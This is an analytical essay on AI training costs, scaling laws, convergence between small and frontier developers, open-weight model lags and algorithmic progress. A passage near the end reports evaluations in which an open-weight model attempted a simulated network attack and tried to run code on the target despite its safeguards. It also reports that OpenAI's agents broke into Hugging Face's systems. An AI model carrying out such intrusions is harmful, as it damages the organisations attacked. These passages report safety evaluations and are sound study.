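Fitting a scaling law to several small models costs far less than training the large model whose performance it predicts. At 20 tokens per parameter and the H100 price of $2.74 an hour, training models with 100 million, 200 million, 400 million and 1 billion parameters would cost about $280 in total, compared with $11,000 for a 7-billion-parameter model. A group could train the whole series three times for each of two competing methods for about $1,700.

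This approach lets a group study training itself, including new optimisers, data mixtures and model designs, without a finished model from a company. However, a group that has only enough compute for the small runs cannot check whether the curve continues to 7 billion parameters, because that run uses 49 times the compute of the largest run in the series.

### Training from scratch on academic hardware

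In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) tested the common assumption that academics cannot train models from scratch. They surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use one to eight GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Only 17% trained models from scratch, and all of those models had fewer than 1 billion parameters.

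They then measured how long such hardware would take to reproduce published models. Their example was Pythia-1B, a language model whose developers had used 64 GPUs for three days. With default software settings, four A100s would need 41 days. Khandelwal and colleagues compiled the code for the chip, used faster versions of common calculations and searched up to 22 combinations of memory-saving techniques. This cut the time to 18 days, or 72 GPU-days instead of the original 192. The search mattered because the median combination was 2.3 times slower than the best.

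| Model | 4 A100s | 8 A100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 18 days | 9 days | 4 days |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 71 days | 35 days | 15 days |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 170 days | 77 days | 32 days |

"$100K or 100 Days: Trade-offs when Pre-Training with Academic Resources" compares the money and time needed to train models on different hardware. Four H100s, in a machine that cost about $130,000, could train Pythia-1B in 8 days, while two RTX 3090s in a $4,000 machine would need 108. These times are extrapolated from a few timed steps on random data, so they leave out crashes and other interruptions. The estimate of $600 per run on H100s also assumes that the machine stays busy for five years. Even so, the paper makes a convincing case that a university group could train a 1-billion-parameter model. At 7 billion, a single run would occupy a whole eight-chip machine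 for one to two and a half months, which leaves little time for other runs to compare it with.

### What low prices leave out

Reported costs have fallen far since then, but they cover very different amounts of work. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1, a reasoning model, in 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which is about 7 GPU-hours, or $19 at $2.74 per GPU-hour. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 worked solutions from Google's Gemini, so the result depended mostly on work that two companies had already paid for. The $19 also excludes the work of choosing those 1,000 problems from about 59,000.

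The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its open-weight model V3 took 2.79 million GPU hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At $2 an hour, this came to $5.6 million. DeepSeek said in the same report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many news stories left this out. If final runs made up the same share of DeepSeek's research computing as at MiniMax and Z.ai, the whole programme would have cost about $25–45 million. DeepSeek later said that R1, the reasoning model that made it famous in January 2025, cost $294,000 to train, but R1 was built on V3.

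Fully open projects release the training data, code and intermediate versions as well as the finished model. Olmo 3, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released in late 2025, is among the best documented. Its largest model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days to train on 1,024 H100s. The institute put the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour; at the October 2026 rate it would be nearly $3.8 million. Neither estimate includes the experiments that preceded the main training run. Other researchers can start from any stage of that work and look up what data the model was trained on before it learned a given fact. That makes Olmo 3 much more useful than s1 for studying how training shapes a model, but it cost more than a hundred thousand times as much.

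### Starting from someone else's model

LoRA, quantization and distillation all start from a model that someone else paid to train. They make existing models much cheaper to adapt, study and run, but do little for a group that wants to make a new one. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish wider use of AI from wider participation in its development, and point out that developers can share a model to very different degrees. Some publish everything, some publish only the parameters, and some let outsiders send queries to a model on the company's own machines. A researcher who can only send queries can distil the answers, if the terms of service allow it, but cannot apply LoRA or quantization independently.

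The developer also decides when to stop sharing, so a laboratory that builds its research programme on one company's open models has no right to the next one. Meta at first gave the parameters of its LLaMA model only to academics and others it approved individually, and outsiders got them because someone leaked them within a week.

Size limits access even to models that anyone may download. Today's leading language models have more than a trillion parameters, according to Thinking Machines Lab. At 4 bits each, a trillion parameters take up 500 GB, so the weights alone would fill more than six 80 GB chips. Most of the academics surveyed by Khandelwal and colleagues could not have loaded such a model, let alone fine-tuned it.

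Outsiders have occasionally built a large model of their own. Seger and colleagues describe BLOOM, which more than 1,000 volunteers developed over a year in a project that Hugging Face coordinated. The model worked in 46 languages. Its makers could choose the languages and the training data, which fine-tuning would not have let them do, but they needed government funding, which France provided.

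## Whether cheaper training closes the gap with the largest laboratories

Training a model as good as BLOOM would cost much less today than it did originally, because the cost of reaching any given level of performance has fallen steeply. But the largest laboratories benefit from the same fall in cost and can use it to train better models.

### The access effect and the performance effect

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a model that correctly classified 93% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain such falls with two functions. The first, f_h, is the price-performance of chips, which turns an investment of i dollars into a number of operations. The second, f_a, is algorithmic efficiency, which turns those operations into performance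 p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means a direct measurement, such as a language model's loss. A capability is something the model can do in the world. Capabilities are harder to measure and may appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly.

The ImageNet figures roughly fit this account. Chips doubled in price-performance about every two years, a fourfold gain between 2017 and 2021. Better algorithms halved the necessary operations every nine months, reducing them about 40-fold over the same period. Together they cut the price about 160-fold, from $1,000 to roughly $6.

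Both functions improve over time. The investment needed to reach a fixed performance p falls, so more groups can afford it, which is the access effect. The performance achievable with a fixed investment i rises, for a large company as much as for a student, which is the performance effect. A published method or a cheaper chip produces both effects at once.

Pilz and colleagues consider three kinds of developer: large compute investors who push the frontier, secondary actors such as companies that build AI into their products, and compute-limited actors such as academics. They give no budgets, so the ones below are illustrative. Suppose each developer's annual budget stays constant, compute efficiency quadruples every year, and reaching capability X takes $100 million of compute in year 0.

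| Developer | Budget | Can train a model with X | Leader's effective compute by then, relative to what X needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large compute investor | $100 million | year 0 | 1 |
| Secondary actor | $1 million | year 3.3 | 100 |
| Academic group | $10,000 | year 6.6 | 10,000 |

The price of X has to fall a hundredfold before the secondary actor can afford it, which takes log 100 / log 4 = 3.3 years if the price falls by a factor of four a year. The academic group waits twice as long, 6.6 years, and will wait that long for the next capability too, because the ratio between the budgets hasn't changed. If efficiency rose sixteenfold a year, the group would have X after 3.3 years, but the leader would still have 10,000 times the group's effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra operations.

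### Ceilings, markets, budgets and secrets

Small groups can catch up where extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and larger budgets have hardly improved them since. The limit can also be practical. For example, a voice-controlled device that understands twenty commands gains nothing from a model that also recognises rare words. In such cases the leader's performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so the others eventually reach the same level.

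The leader may keep its customers even after rivals catch up. Pilz and colleagues mention Google, which built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, so switching to an equally good rival would be inconvenient. Early profits can also pay for economies of scale. In zero-sum competition, even a tiny advantage matters a great deal, as in algorithmic trading, where the slightly faster program takes the profit. Smaller companies may do better by specialising. Several have built models for finance or programming that beat GPT-4 in those fields despite being much weaker in general.

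The table's least realistic assumption is that budgets stay constant. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and the largest companies accounted for most of that growth. If the leader in the table doubled its budget every year while the academic group stayed at $10,000, the group would wait about nine years for a capability that the leader first reached in year 5. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the record cost of a training run had for years grown even faster, by a factor of 2.4 a year.

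Developers may also differ in f_a and f_h. OpenAI described the design, data and training of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Methods that companies keep secret spread when they leak, when staff change jobs, or when someone else has the same idea. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own AI chips, which their own teams can probably use earlier and more cheaply than outside customers.

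Released weights have the opposite effect, because a group that downloads a model can skip the years of waiting shown in the table. Efficiency affects a developer's decision to release weights only indirectly, for example by making it cheaper for another company to train a rival model and give it away.

### The argument for convergence

A constant ratio between budgets does not imply a constant difference between models. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will bring small and large developers together even if the large ones increase their spending exponentially. A "meek" model is one that somebody trains on a small, fixed budget. They use a scaling law with these constants:

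L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The loss has a floor of 1.7, and the first term is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. The paper's meek developer spends $1,000 on each model. In year 0, which the paper dates to 2017, that buys 10²⁰ operations and matches the state of the art.

Each year, chips deliver 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. Everyone benefits from both improvements, so effective compute on a fixed budget grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92-fold a year. The frontier developer also increases its spending 3.57-fold each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold.

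| Year | Meek developer's reducible loss | Frontier's reducible loss | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 3.3 | 0.423 | 0.220 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 52 |

At first the frontier developer pulls away, because its extra money removes a lot of loss. Later it has little left to remove, while the meek developer continues to improve with shared progress. The difference peaks at

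t = ln( ln(14) / ln(3.92) ) / (0.155 × ln(3.57)) ≈ 3.3 years

This formula does not include the size of the starting budget. A larger budget only moves year 0 to the later date when that budget could train a state-of-the-art model. GPT-2, for example, cost $25,000–50,000 to train in 2019, so the frontier's advantage over a developer with that much money should have peaked in the early to mid-2020s. The timing depends heavily on the exponent, and with the lower one that Kaplan's group estimated in 2020, the peak comes after nine or ten years.

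The assumed spending path is fairly realistic. The frontier developer pays about $340 million for a training run in year 10, and by mid-2026, which corresponds to year 9, the most expensive real training run had already cost hundreds of millions. When Gundlach and colleagues stopped the growth in investment after five years, the difference in loss hardly changed.

Convergence is projected to be faster for people who only run models. The projection assumes that the price of running a model of given quality falls ninefold a year, so a fixed budget per token pays for a model nine times as large each year. Under the usual rule of thumb, a model nine times as large takes 81 times the compute to train. The training compute of the largest model a user can afford to run therefore grows much faster than that of the frontier, until the user can afford the best model available. This only helps if somebody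 has trained that model and lets others use it.

How much a small difference in loss matters is less clear. Gundlach and colleagues suggest measuring how much human text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. Their formula divides 2.65 by the loss difference, which gives 13 tokens at the peak and 30 after ten years, about the length of a long sentence. The required amount of text more than doubles, as they predict, but if an ideal observer needs only one sentence to tell the models apart, they are not nearly identical. Ordinary readers would need far more text, so they might well not notice the difference.

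They acknowledge other limits. The argument covers models that learn to imitate a fixed body of text, and they are unsure whether convergence still applies when a company changes what the model learns by training it on its own successful attempts or on synthetic data. Even a small difference in skill can decide who wins a contest. The calculation also gives the meek developer the full 2.8-fold yearly gain from algorithms, but there is evidence that small budgets receive much less.

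### Bounded and unbounded measures

In the last two columns of the table, the difference in reducible loss falls by more than half between year 3.3 and year 10, while the ratio rises from about two to seven. The small developer is therefore catching up by the first measure but falling further behind by the second.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson co-wrote, corrects the original argument on this point. Let P(C) be any smooth measure of performance that never falls as compute C rises. Two developers start with the same effective compute C₀, which grows each year by a factor of a for one and a larger factor b for the other. The question is whether the performance gap after t years, P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀), shrinks to zero as t grows.

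If P has an upper limit, it always does. Both developers approach the same limit, one sooner than the other, and near the limit there is no room left for a gap. If P has no upper limit, the gap closes only if P grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute:

P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

This second result requires that the slope of P, plotted against log log C, eventually only rises or only falls. The result could fail for a measure that kept switching between fast and slow growth forever.

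The double logarithm arises because both developers' compute grows exponentially. Taking the logarithm once gives t × log b and t × log a, which still move apart, but their ratio settles at log b / log a. Taking the logarithm again turns that ratio into a constant difference, which is 0.66 for growth rates of 14 and 3.92. Hardly any useful measure grows more slowly than log log C, which rises by only 0.69 when compute goes from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations, so in practice gaps persist unless the measure is bounded.

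Many capabilities have a natural measure of each kind.

| Capability | Bounded measure | Related unbounded measure |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | share of correct answers | number of nines of reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on) |
| Programming | success rate on one-hour tasks | longest task the model can usually complete |
| Playing a game without draws | win rate against a fixed opponent | playing strength |

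The first row follows from the scaling law. If a model has to get every token of an answer right, its error rate is roughly proportional to its reducible loss. Each halving of the error rate then takes about 90 times as much compute. The number of nines in the model's accuracy grows in proportion to log C, so the frontier developer's lead over the meek one, measured in nines, grows by the same amount every year. On a test scored out of 100%, both end up close to full marks.

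For programming, Fogelson and colleagues use data from METR, which measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a person. They assume that the frontier's task length doubles every seven months and that a meek developer follows the same path at 55% of the speed, starting level with the frontier at GPT-4 in March 2023. Their constants give the following results, which they describe as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

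| | Frontier, after 5 years | Meek, after 5 years | Frontier, after 10 years | Meek, after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | about 14,000 hours | 67 hours |
| Success on one-hour tasks | 96% | 69% | over 99.9% | 97% |

After ten years, an engineer who delegates an hour's work at a time and then checks it would find the two models almost equally good, but a company that wants to delegate a project lasting several years could use only one of them.

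In computer chess, the gap has already closed for some purposes but not for others. The strongest programs still improve with more computing, so the gap in playing strength remains. But a program on a cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, so the gap closed long ago for anyone who only wants to beat humans.

Convergence on a bounded measure may also take a long time, because the gap grows before it shrinks. For a regulator or a university planning for the next five years, the gap could keep growing throughout that period. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the division into bounded and unbounded measures stays the same if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially. Convergence would then take longer. They add that companies can sustain exponential spending only if their revenue keeps up, and if it doesn't, the gap in compute may itself shrink.

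### Matching a result and being first

A group trying to reproduce last year's result succeeds once its model matches the published one, and it doesn't need a better model. The access effect lets groups reproduce more and more of these results. Khandelwal's group could reproduce Pythia-1B in 18 days on four A100s, and each gain in efficiency shortens that time or allows another repetition. The same is true of research that needs a model just good enough to show some behaviour, such as following instructions or solving school mathematics. Once a group can afford to train such a model, it can do the experiment, however far the frontier has moved.

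Being first is different because it depends on what everyone else has done. Fogelson and colleagues call such rewards positional and exclude them from their theorems, which compare scores rather than ranks. They point out that the frontier model keeps some advantage at any given date, possibly a tiny one, so a prize for the best model can go to the largest spender every time even as the scores converge. A researcher who wants to be the first to describe a new capability of very large models is competing for that kind of prize.

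The gap can be measured in years as well as in loss. In the convergence example, the meek developer moves along the frontier's path at 52% of the speed (ln 3.92 / ln 14). After ten years, its model is as good as the frontier model of year 5.2, so it is 4.8 years behind. This delay grows by almost half a year every year, even as the difference in loss shrinks towards zero. The delay often matters more to scientists than the difference in loss, because by the time a group can afford to train the kind of model it wants to study, the company that built the first one may have answered the question, or the field may have stopped using that kind of model.

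Much research does not depend on being first. Researchers can study how a model acquires grammar, or how one training example affects later behaviour, as well on a five-year-old design as on a new one, provided that the findings carry over. Companies may also never study such questions. Pilz and colleagues expect people to explore a considerably wider range of uses once individuals and small collectives gain a capability, because these groups have broader interests than commercial developers. On this view, cheaper training would widen the range of research even if the same laboratories continued to make advances first.

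### How far open-weight models trail

Most of the data on real gaps concern open-weight models, which trail the best models by much less time than in the convergence example. Epoch AI compares models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average delay was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score higher. Epoch AI had found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap may have widened slightly, but the difference is too small to show a trend.

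In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used a different index in December and matched each open model to the date on which a publicly available proprietary model first reached its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open models on 3 December with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. This lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, so launch-day figures understate the usual gap.

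Open-weight models often lag further behind on tests of particular skills, especially in cybersecurity. Two government institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now test open-weight models regularly. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) uses a separate cyber index, on which the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a seven-month gap on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

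| Test | Open-weight model | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Index, January–May 2026 (Epoch AI) | best available each day | 4 months on average |
| General benchmarks, April 2026 (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| Short cyber tasks, mid-2026 (UK AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack, mid-2026 (UK AISI) | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | open-weight models | about 7 months |
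| Cyber index, October 2026 (Lee and Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Progress Index, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

How far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags depends heavily on the test. It was eight months behind on CAISI's benchmarks and five months behind on UK AISI's short cyber tasks, but in the simulated attack it did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the cyber frontier even when new. For this reason, Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap as a single distance, which hides the capabilities in which open models lag.

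The general indices probably understate the delay. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Closed laboratories also hold back some of their most capable models, so the comparison omits them.

Open models do very well on price. In UK AISI's tests, tasks that both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues compared the best model overall with the best one priced at $0.50–1 per million tokens, and found that scores on a general-knowledge test had converged remarkably. When they instead compared models by number of parameters, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. They called those data inconclusive, but the contrast fits their theory that users of cheap models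 catch up sooner than people who train them.

Bounded and unbounded measures give different results here too. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to estimate that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. It concludes that either kind will do for tasks under eight hours, but that tasks of 8 to 12 hours still need a closed model, and that open models will be able to do them about four months later.

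None of this shows that a developer with a small fixed budget can keep up, because the companies behind these open models have larger budgets. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. At the working speed and H100 rental price used earlier, the final run would cost about $11 million. That is far more than a university department could afford, yet the run used only about a ninth to a twelfth of the computation in Epoch AI's more speculative estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score six months later. The delay has stayed at a few months because these companies' budgets grow too, and possibly because they learn from the leaders' models. The figures indicate how long a research group will have to wait for a good model to download, but the convergence example suggests it would have to wait years before training one itself.

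### Wider access and dangerous capabilities

Anything that lets a small laboratory obtain a capable model also lets a criminal obtain one. Pilz and colleagues use their model to predict that large compute investors will usually be the first to train an AI system that can, for example, break into computer systems or help to design a pathogen. They expect the access effect to then give the same ability to more and more people, some of them malicious or careless, with each additional person making it harder to agree on precautions.

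The test results partly support the concern. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers an open-weight model that Moonshot announced in July. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so a well-run company would be a much harder target. In another test, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, but it never succeeded. The best closed models did so in about half of the 41 cases.

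A company that keeps its model on its own machines can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. UK AISI points out that releasing the weights gives up these options for good, since anyone can copy the model and train away its refusals. The delay of four to seven months between closed and open models therefore gives defenders a short time to prepare, by using the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses.

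Fogelson and colleagues divide dangers, as they do measures, into bounded and unbounded. A bounded danger depends on crossing a fixed threshold, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Small developers will eventually cross that threshold too, so restricting their access to chips can only delay them. The number of targets somebody can attack at once is unbounded, so the advantage there stays with whoever has the most computing power, which may be the defenders.

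Because large developers reach new capabilities first, Pilz and colleagues want governments to require them to test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find, so that society can prepare before others catch up. Cloud companies would check who rents large clusters and for what. Developers could offer their stronger models for defence, and governments could control the physical inputs to an attack, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. For capabilities that favour the attacker too heavily, developers might have to pause together, or governments might have to ban some lines of research.

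Rules that apply only above a certain amount of compute become weaker as algorithms improve. The European Union focuses on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the United States has used a threshold of 10²⁶. With Gundlach and colleagues' 2.8-fold yearly gain, a developer could match a model at the European threshold five years later with 5.8 × 10²² operations, which would cost about $110,000 on H100s at the October 2026 price. They suggest that governments may have to look at data, algorithms and research breakthroughs as well as compute. Some specialised models never reach such thresholds. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and took about 10²⁰ operations to train, less than $200 of H100 time today. They think similar biological tools could contribute to weapons development.

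Defenders of openness answer that open models also protect people. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. One successful defence doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from open weights. According to the article, the White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk reportedly do not yet cover open models.

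The objection is much stronger against releasing the weights of the most capable models than against giving universities more computing. Someone who downloads such a model is within months of the frontier, while a group that trains its own on a small budget is years behind, with capabilities that defenders have had time to study. Pilz and colleagues propose structured access, in which the developer gives the weights only to responsible researchers. This would still allow some research that needs the weights, including UK AISI's own work on model transparency. But the developer, or whoever runs the scheme, would decide which researchers count as responsible, and a small university with no record in the field might find it harder to prove that its researchers qualify than a famous one would.

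## Efficiency gains that appear only at large scale

The convergence example assumed that better algorithms help a $1,000 training run as much as a $100 million one, which may overstate the benefit to small developers. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of published language models and estimated that the compute required for a given performance had fallen by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain that reduction by experiment, but at small scale they could account for less than a 100-fold gain.

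They attribute most of the rest to two changes whose benefit grows with the amount of compute. A large company can therefore save a much larger share of its computing than a university that adopts the same published method.

### How fast algorithms improve

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two main ways to estimate algorithmic progress. The simpler way is to pick a level of performance and measure how quickly the compute required to reach it falls. Usually only a handful of models perform at any one level, so a single unusual pair can produce an absurd estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a 244-million-fold gain per year.

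Researchers can also fit a statistical model to many systems at once. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score. They measured how much extra compute raises that score within a family of models with the same training recipe, and credited algorithms with the remaining improvement. Their central estimate of the algorithmic gain was sixfold a year. But the estimate was fourfold using one generation of Meta's Llama models and twentyfold using another, and the full range ran from no gain to 50-fold. They had too little data to test whether the gain depends on scale, so they assumed it doesn't.

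Other central estimates range from about 3-fold to 20-fold a year. Parker Whitfill has criticised Ho's 2024 study for assuming that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date, and Epoch AI concedes that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes training done after the main run, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

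### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues measure an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. If the old method takes compute C to reach a certain loss and the new one reaches it with C/f, the gain is f. They allow f to change with C, whereas earlier studies mostly treated it as fixed.

They began with ablation experiments, which involve removing one component from a model and measuring how much worse the model trains without it. Their model was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with only 3.6 million parameters.

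| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising numbers before each block of the network | normalising after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | older schedules | under 1.05 |

These savings overlap. When the researchers reversed four of the newer choices together, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, less than the 3.55-fold loss predicted from the individual gains. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine may run worse there than it did in the Model T, which makes the modern engine look like a bigger advance than it was.

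Together, all the tested changes since 2012, including the switch to transformers, improved efficiency 7.9-fold at this scale. Published estimates for improvements outside these tests are about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying all these gains gives about 76-fold.

### LSTMs and transformers

Before transformers appeared in 2017, many language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a text one token at a time and carry a running memory forward. A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes, tuned the learning rate for each and fitted a scaling law to the best results. Above a floor of 1.9, the losses were

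transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two expressions equal gives a compute-equivalent gain proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a loss of 3.4 above the floor and 29 times at 2.5. At 2017 compute levels, the curves imply a gain of about 77 times. Ho's 2024 study had attributed a 60-fold gain to the same switch.

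Most other changes had little effect on the slope. A transformer without the improvements made after 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093, and the choice of optimiser also made little difference.

The other scale-dependent change was Hoffmann's correction to the balance between parameters and data. Kaplan's earlier scaling law implied that developers should spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. Following it does little harm at small scale, but the error grows with the amount of compute. By the paper's formula, the correction improves efficiency only about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ operations, roughly the 1-billion-parameter run in the earlier cost table, but 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²², the paper's figure for 2023 compute levels.

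| Source of the gain at 2023 compute levels | Gain | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

Together the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the reconstructed progress, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The reconstructed total is smaller than the original 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. This gap could come from better data, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation.

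On this account, much of the efficiency gain that seemed to come from a steady flow of new ideas came from growth in compute. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, and each increase raised the benefit of the transformer without any new invention. The measured rate of improvement therefore depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold.

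At 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the period. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in computing power every two years, would give a 32-fold improvement in a decade. Small groups may therefore have gained more from cheaper chips than from better algorithms.

### How much the extrapolation can bear

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figure extends their curve more than 100,000-fold. Small errors in the slope grow very large over that range. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% and kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total efficiency gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most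 of the gain.

They also acknowledge that better settings might improve the LSTM, since researchers spent years learning to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison at a larger scale. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017, and Epoch AI understood from the lead author that a shortage of compute had kept them small. At that size, the experiments could not settle why large laboratories gain more from algorithms.

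Replies have mostly accepted the direction of the paper's result but disputed its size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the paper understates the effect, because it treats the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold. Two other studies found that this gain grows with compute, but they disagree on its size. One put it at 7-fold at 10²² operations and the other at 20-fold at only 10²⁰.

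*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), whose author admits to having no experience training language models, offers a guess that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and well-chosen settings, amount to less than a 10-fold gain. It also mentions work that the paper leaves out, such as techniques that let models handle long texts.

Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* provides the best independent check at small scale. The experiment paired each year's published training recipe with each year's public text collection. Between 2019 and 2025, the compute needed to reach the same score on a set of fairly easy tests fell 1.57-fold a year. This is close to the 1.5-fold a year implied by a 100-fold gain over 11 years, although the experiment included no LSTMs and its runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations.

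Evidence from GPT-2 points to faster progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Training time also falls when software keeps the chips busier, which a count of operations would miss. Another project, nanochat, matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests a rough breakdown of this 600-fold fall in cost: 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning methods, 2.5-fold from software tuned to the chips and 8-fold from better data. The breakdown is a guess, but excluding hardware leaves a 100-fold gain from software and data over seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. I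 would treat 1.5-fold a year as the low end for small budgets.

### What slower gains do to convergence

Suppose that, in the convergence example, algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year for the small developer but still improve 2.8-fold for the frontier developer. If chips still improve 1.4-fold a year for both, the small developer's effective compute grows about 2.1-fold a year instead of 3.92-fold.

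| Year | Difference in loss, same gain for both | Difference in loss, slower gain for the small developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

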